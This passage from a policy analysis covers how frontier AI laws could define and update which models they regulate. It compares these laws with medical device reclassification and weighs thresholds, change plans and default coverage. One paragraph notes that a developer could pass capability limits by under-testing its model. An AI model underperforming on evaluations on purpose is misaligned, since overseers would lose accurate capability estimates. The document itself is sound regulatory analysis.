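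For hacking, the acceptance test could use the time horizons that AISI measures. Suppose the approved model has a horizon of 4 hours with a budget of 50 million tokens, and the plan allows updates to raise it to at most 6 hours. If each update increases the horizon by 20 percent, the first reaches 4.8 hours, the second about 5.8 and the third about 6.9. The third fails, although it is only 20 percent above the version before it. As in the feeding tube example, the whole confidence interval should be within the limit.

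An AI developer passes this test when its model does badly, so it could pass by using a low token budget, poor tools or testers who don't try very hard. The maker of a medical device that looks for misplaced feeding tubes has good reason to test it in good conditions, because the device has to find the tubes to pass. Besides specifying the test conditions, the plan should probably have an outside evaluator run the tests or at least repeat some of them.

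Unforeseen abilities are the hardest to plan for, because a general-purpose model has no intended use to set the limits of its plan. The plan could require the developer to stop releasing updates under it and carry out a full assessment if broad testing or monitoring found a serious ability or tendency that the plan did not mention, or an improvement much larger than the developer had forecast. A plan could also expire after six months, which would require a broader review of the model even if every update had passed.

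A stopping rule works only if somebody notices the problem. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's usual tests because they did not cover what went wrong. The plan should therefore let expert testers halt a release over a concern they can't yet measure. It should also require the developer to release each update to a small group of users first and keep the previous version ready. OpenAI could begin withdrawing its update after three days because it ran the model on its own servers. A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, so changes to open-weight models need the full assessment before release.

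## Who can move the line, and how quickly?

A change plan would keep one model's classification up to date. The definition of the regulated class can also go out of date, and then someone has to move the line for every model. Medical device regulators have done this many times, in both directions, and the dates of their decisions give some idea of how long it takes. AI law has a much shorter record, so this section mostly compares the powers that different AI laws give regulators.

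### A lower class for a new kind of device

Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 so that the FDA could move new types of device out of Class III, where they start by default. At first, a company had to apply through the ordinary route and fail before it could use De Novo. Since 2012, companies have been able to apply for De Novo directly.

In April 2018 the FDA used this route for IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its output is an instruction to a primary care clinic either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year. IDx-DR was the first device the FDA allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

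The manufacturer tested it on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, none of whom had a known history of the eye disease. The FDA's decision summary gives results for the 819 people whose images could be analysed, checked against specialists' readings of more detailed images:

| | More than mild disease | Mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR said to refer the patient | 173 | 65 |
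| IDx-DR said to test again in a year | 25 | 556 |

The device caught 87.4 percent of the patients it should have referred and cleared 89.5 percent of the others. About 27 percent of its referrals were unnecessary, and about 4 percent of the patients it cleared had the disease.

The FDA lowered the device to Class II but kept requirements that address its particular risks. These special controls also apply to later products of the same type. Manufacturers must test the software under the conditions in which clinics will use it and train the staff who take the photographs. They must also have a protocol that describes how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

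The FDA decided on IDx-DR 89 days after the company applied, not counting the time the company had spent on the trial. This was faster than usual because the FDA gave the device priority. Its normal goal for a De Novo decision is 150 days, excluding time spent waiting for the company. The decision also helped competitors. In August 2020 the FDA cleared a similar product, EyeArt, through the ordinary 510(k) process by comparison with IDx-DR.

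### Reclassifying a device that is already on the market

The FDA has been much slower to move existing types of device. In 1998 it approved ImageChecker, a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to look at again. Programs of this kind were in Class III, so each needed individual approval. In June 2018 the FDA proposed moving several of them to Class II, including software for finding lung nodules on chest X-rays and decay on dental X-rays. It issued the final order in January 2020, 19 months after the proposal and more than 21 years after the first approval.

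By then the classes no longer matched the risks. In July 2017 the FDA had used De Novo to put QuantX in Class II. QuantX helps radiologists judge whether a breast lesion is cancerous. For two and a half years, software that assessed a lesion was in a lower class than older software that only pointed one out. A regulator that classifies new products promptly but rarely revisits old ones can easily end up with such inconsistencies.

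The FDA can also exempt a Class II device from 510(k) review. On 15 January 2021, in the last days of President Trump's first term, the US health department proposed permanent exemptions for 83 types of Class II device, including several kinds of radiology AI. It relied largely on the small number of reports of harm in an FDA database. A lack of reports is weak evidence that radiology AI is safe, because a radiologist who overlooks a tumour may never learn that the program overlooked it too. The next administration withdrew the proposal in April.

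At the end of 2025 the FDA asked for comments on a petition from Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, for a narrower exemption. It would let a company with clearance for one product of a given type sell others of that type without a new review, if it monitored them in use. Like the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, the exemption would rely on what the agency knows about a company, but the company would first have to get one product through the normal process.

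### Rule 11 and Europe's moving deadlines

The EU, by contrast, moved much of its medical software into stricter classes. Under the directive that governed devices until 2021, most stand-alone software was in Class I, and manufacturers certified it themselves. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. It put most stand-alone software in Class IIa or higher, where an outside assessor has to check it.

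The EU adopted the regulation in April 2017, to apply from May 2020. In late 2019, it gave Class I products that were moving to a higher class until May 2024 to comply. Because of the pandemic, it delayed the regulation's start to May 2021. There were too few assessors, and in 2023 the EU extended the 2024 deadline to the end of 2028. A program that was in Class I before May 2021 can therefore stay on the market without an outside assessment for more than 11 years after legislators decided it needed one.

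To get the extra time, the manufacturer must have applied to an assessor by May 2024, and it loses the extension if it significantly changes the product's design or intended purpose. The second condition stops companies from using the old rules for effectively new products, but it also discourages them from improving old ones.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to revise Rule 11 so that some software with a medical purpose could return to Class I. Parliament and the Council must agree to the change. If they agree before the end of 2028, some programs will remain self-certified without anyone outside the company ever having checked them. Companies that complied early will have paid for an outside assessment that their slower competitors avoided.

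### A court reverses the FDA

The FDA also tried to widen its own scope and lost. Many laboratories design and run their own diagnostic tests instead of buying kits. For decades the FDA maintained that these laboratory-developed tests were medical devices but generally did not enforce the rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in enforcement over four years. The rule added ten words to the definition of a diagnostic product to make clear that a product could be a device even if its manufacturer was a laboratory.

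Two trade associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the whole rule, about five weeks before its first requirements were due to begin. The judge held that a device is a physical product and that a laboratory's test is a professional service, which Congress had dealt with in a different statute. The FDA did not appeal, and in September it removed the ten words.

The FDA had public health reasons for the rule and had claimed the power for decades. Neither was enough, because Congress had not clearly given it that power.

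| Change to the class | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR enters Class II | Application, January 2018 | Decision, April 2018 | 3 months |
| Image analysis software moves from Class III to II | Proposal, June 2018 | Final order, January 2020 | 19 months |
| FDA tries to regulate laboratory-developed tests | Proposal, October 2023 | Court ruling, March 2025 | 18 months, with no lasting change |
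| Rule 11 moves software out of Class I | Adoption, April 2017 | Last deadline, December 2028 | 11 years and 8 months |

Lowering the class for one new product was quickest, partly because the applicant wanted the change and supplied the evidence. When regulators raised the requirements for products already on sale, the affected companies had reason to resist or ask for more time. A legislator writing a frontier AI law should likewise expect tightening requirements to take longer than loosening them.

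### The Commission's power over 10^25

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission directly change the Act's compute threshold. Under Article 51(3), the Commission is to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The article allows the Commission to raise or lower the threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators.

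The Commission would do this by a delegated act, which changes certain details of a law without a full legislative procedure. It first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. With the usual four weeks for public comments on a draft, the fastest realistic change would take about four months, or about seven with an extension. That delay is tolerable if the regulator starts promptly. At Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold yearly efficiency gains, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a little under half in four months and by almost two-thirds in seven.

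The Commission has been slow to start updating the threshold, which was about two and a half years old by April 2026. Bertuzzi reported that month that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and the rules were due to become enforceable in August.

Part of the difficulty is that "update" could mean two opposite things. The concern in Bertuzzi's report that tens of models will soon cross 10^25 FLOP is a reason to raise the threshold, while Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models is a reason to keep it where it is or to add tests that do not depend on compute. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would make the list of models shorter but worse. The Commission's power under Article 51(3) is broad enough for a better answer, since it could raise the threshold for small developers' models and use new benchmarks to find strong models below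 it. But whether the Commission may set different thresholds for different developers is open to argument, because the article provides only for amending the thresholds and supplementing the indicators.

### California's yearly review

Only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

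Bills that California's governor signs in the autumn normally take effect the following January, as SB 53 did. Unless two-thirds of each house voted for an urgent measure, a recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore be unlikely to change the law before January 2028. By then, the evidence behind the recommendation would be at least a year old.

The yearly report still has some use, because a department must review the evidence by a fixed date, which Article 51(3) does not require of the Commission. Legislators who ignore a published recommendation also have to explain why. And California may reopen the law for other reasons. *Policy can still work on short timelines*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), reports that the state announced proposals in November 2026 that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A bill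 on that scale would be an obvious place to add a new definition.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have been more flexible. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares its successive versions. The bill the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. As training became more efficient, that clause would have covered models trained with less compute, with no need to amend the law. But developers would have had to work out how well a 2024 model trained with that much compute would perform. Legislators later removed the clause. The final version let a state agency set a new compute threshold from January 2027. The original threshold would have stayed in force unless the agency changed it.

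### A federal power that works in one direction

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July 2026, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change the 10^26 threshold by regulation, along with the revenue and spending tests for large companies. But under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the official could only "increase" them.

Allowing the official only to raise the thresholds is sensible for the revenue and spending tests, because inflation slowly brings smaller companies over a fixed sum of money. For compute, it deals with only half of the problem. The official could raise the threshold to stop the law from covering ordinary models as training budgets grow, but could not lower it to cover a dangerous model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations.

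The bill seems inconsistent on this point. It directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that do not, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower the threshold. An Under Secretary who followed the criteria might conclude that the threshold should be 2 × 10^25 but have no power to set it there.

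The timetable is also slow. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for changing them or leaving them alone. A change would go through public consultation and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. A long notice period gives companies time to prepare for new duties, but raising a threshold only removes duties. A developer the government had decided not to regulate would have to keep complying for another six months. General US administrative law exempts rules that relieve a restriction from even its usual 30-day wait.

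*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the bill's rulemaking power as "narrow". The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of outside assessors, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is large enough to matter. California leaves companies to decide which changes are large enough, whereas the bill would settle this by rule.

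An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, doubts that a new office could meet these deadlines. As introduced, the bill creates the Under Secretary's post but does not authorise a budget or special hiring powers, and it gives the office very little ability to charge fees. The essay recommends making more use of CAISI instead of starting a new office. An office that is late with its first rules is also unlikely to reconsider the definition's thresholds early.

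Two other bills would leave the decision with Congress. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, from Biometric Update, describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that also sets its initial threshold at 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would not take effect until Congress approved it by joint resolution. This is nearly as difficult as passing a new law, because a joint resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature. An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. The secretary would have had to base them on dangerous capabilities, so Congress could have started with a compute threshold and later replaced it.

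### The three bills of late 2026

By December 2026, Congress had moved on to debating stricter proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
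| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards and evaluators inside companies |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | The government |

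Hashim and colleagues reported that the revised FRONTIER Act sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. This addition could widen what a company has to assess without changing which companies the law covers.

The definition matters most under the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, because a developer wrongly covered by the law could not release its model until a regulator approved it. Developers would therefore have a much stronger reason to challenge the definition in court.

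The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. With these powers, it could respond to a new danger by changing a covered company's duties, so it would have less need to change the definition. It could still do little about a developer that the definition left out.

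Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The statement does not define a frontier model or specify who could change the definition. Beyer adds that the sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text, so they have time to settle both points.

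Hashim and colleagues think timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. By then, efficiency gains would have made any compute threshold in the law badly outdated, so Congress should either set a threshold suited to the date the main rules begin or require the agency to reconsider it just before then.

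### Giving the definition to an agency

Congress could state the purpose of the definition and let an agency work out the details. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, agencies can change a regulation more easily than Congress can amend a statute, and they can build up expertise that congressional offices lack. But the paper adds that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. Laws often use both, with a general definition in the statute and a more technical one in a regulation.

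President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was built this way. It described dangerous models in general terms and told the Commerce Department to define and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. It used 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the department did so, which gave companies a usable rule from the first day. The arrangement ended before anyone could tell how well it worked.

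The power to change a threshold's number is not enough when the regulator needs to measure something else. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid damaging the American computer industry. The unit of measurement then became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let its Under Secretary change the training compute threshold but not replace training compute with another measure.

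US agencies can be slow too, normally taking from several months to several years to make a rule. An agency must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. For economically important rules, a review by the White House budget office typically adds several more months. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China without the usual 30-day wait. Congress can also set a deadline for a rule or shorten the consultation.

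The agency then has to defend its definition in court. Until 2024, a doctrine called Chevron deference required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright*, and an agency now wins only if the court finds its interpretation persuasive. The judge in the laboratory-test case relied on that decision.

The Institute for Law & AI's paper illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor", and in 2010 the department interpreted the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's reading because it was reasonable. Today, a court would decide for itself which reading fitted the statute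 better.

If Congress explicitly tells an agency to define "frontier model", *Loper Bright* does not prevent the agency from doing so. The agency is more likely to lose in court if its power is narrow or implied. For example, an agency with authority only to change a compute figure might lose if it switched to a capability test, even if compute had become a poor measure of capability. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary "increase" the threshold, so a court would almost certainly block an attempt to use that power to lower it.

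A very broad power would let unelected officials decide which companies to regulate, and courts might find it unconstitutional for Congress to delegate so much. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is currently easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935. Some commentators expect the Court to make the test stricter, perhaps by requiring Congress to settle all the important policy questions and leave only details to agencies.

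The FRONTIER Act's criteria would probably satisfy the present test, since they tell the Under Secretary which risks to cover and what evidence to consider. Congress could keep those criteria, let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold, and expressly allow a capability test as an alternative to compute. That power would be broad but have a clear purpose, and it would be much easier to defend than one an agency had to infer from the statute.

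### Speed and certainty

Developers can rely less on a definition that a regulator can change quickly. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director determines the threshold for a covered model and could presumably revise it the same way, without public consultation. No other regulator has a quicker method, but a company could plan a training run around the government's last answer and find that the secret threshold had changed before the model was finished.

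| Law or bill | Who can change the threshold | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director | Consultation with other officials |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 to 6 months for objections |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only | Public consultation, then 180 days |
| SB 53 | California's legislature | A new statute |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress, if the Energy Secretary proposes it | A joint resolution |

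A law can give developers certainty without requiring the same notice for every change. Developers need warning when a regulator lowers a threshold, because they may have to write a safety framework or arrange tests, but they don't need it when a threshold rises. A law could therefore let increases take effect at once and require six months' notice of decreases. The regulator should set each lower threshold to suit the conditions it expects when the change takes effect.

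A legislature could also write a schedule of changes into the statute. If the threshold began at 10^26 in 2027 and halved every January, everyone would know that it would be 2.5 × 10^25 in 2029. The regulator could pause the schedule if too many harmless models came into the regulated class. The schedule would be slower than the estimated rate of progress, but the threshold would keep falling even if officials were busy or unwilling to act, whereas under SB 1047 it would have stayed the same until the agency changed it.

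The regulator would still need a way to deal with a single surprising model. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold, and that decision affects one company, which can respond to it. Lowering the threshold to catch the same model would also bring in every other model above the new figure. A designation power therefore lets a regulator change the general rule slowly without ignoring an urgent case in the meantime.

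### Covered until shown otherwise

Device law has a more radical way to avoid being late. A new type of device starts in Class III, and the company has to show that a lower class is enough. The FDA therefore does not have to notice the device and decide that it is dangerous first. A frontier law could likewise cover new models until their developers showed that they should not be covered.

The Institute for Law & AI's paper discusses a similar approach in US chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and anything not on the list counts as "new" and needs clearance. An AI law could likewise cover models that regulators do not yet understand and stop covering them as they become familiar. According to the paper, this would be hard to put into practice without either a proxy for unknown abilities or a formal procedure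 for sorting models.

Chemicals law also shows two ways such a default can go wrong. When the agency drew up its first list, it included about 62,000 substances already in use, most of which nobody had properly tested. An AI law that treated every existing model as familiar would make the same mistake. The second problem was that, until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if the agency did not act within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to reach a decision first. In an AI law, a default of "covered until shown otherwise" would mean little if a system counted as approved whenever an overworked office failed to respond.

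Some models should also stay in the regulated class even when the regulator understands them well. A model that can break into banks, for example, should leave the class only if its abilities fall below a dangerous level or defences improve enough to make them harmless. The FDA lowered the class for retinal software because it understood the software and also had controls that dealt with the errors.

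The default needs a boundary to exclude thousands of harmless models, and the EU's rebuttable presumption at 10^25 FLOP already provides one. A legislature could extend the presumption to every new general-purpose model from a company that meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. This would cover that company's distilled models but not a startup's, so the regulator would still need the power to designate individual models.

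Waiting times depend on how many models fall within the boundary. If 30 new models do each year and each review takes 89 days, as IDx-DR's did, about 7 will be under review at any time. With 200 models a year and 150-day reviews, that rises to about 82. Each review may also need experts whom AI companies want to hire. Counting every fine-tuned version as a new model would make the queue far longer.

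Most reviews could be fairly simple if the developer only had to show that its model was no more capable, in the areas that matter, than one the regulator had already examined and released from the class. The developer would not have to prove that the model was safe. The regulator should compare every model with a small set of fixed references. If each newly released model could serve as the comparison for the next, small increases in capability would add up, as small differences between medical devices have through "predicate creep". If the evidence was unclear, as METR's was on research acceleration at Anthropic, the developer's model would stay in the class.

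How fair the default is depends mainly on what a developer has to do while it waits. Light duties would barely burden a wrongly covered company, but five months without permission to release a model could use up most of the model's commercial life, because competitors would have released something better by then. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would both let the government stop a release, so a broad default would be a serious burden under either, unless the regulator could provisionally allow the release of models clearly behind the frontier.

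If the duties are light, the default also solves part of the legal problem with delegation. Congress would decide to include the whole group, and the agency would only let models out. An agency seldom has to defend itself in court against a company it has released from duties, whereas the FDA had to defend bringing laboratories in. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds but never lower them would be reasonable in a law that began with a threshold low enough to include nearly every model worth examining. At 10^26, some of those models are already outside, and the Under Secretary could not bring them back.
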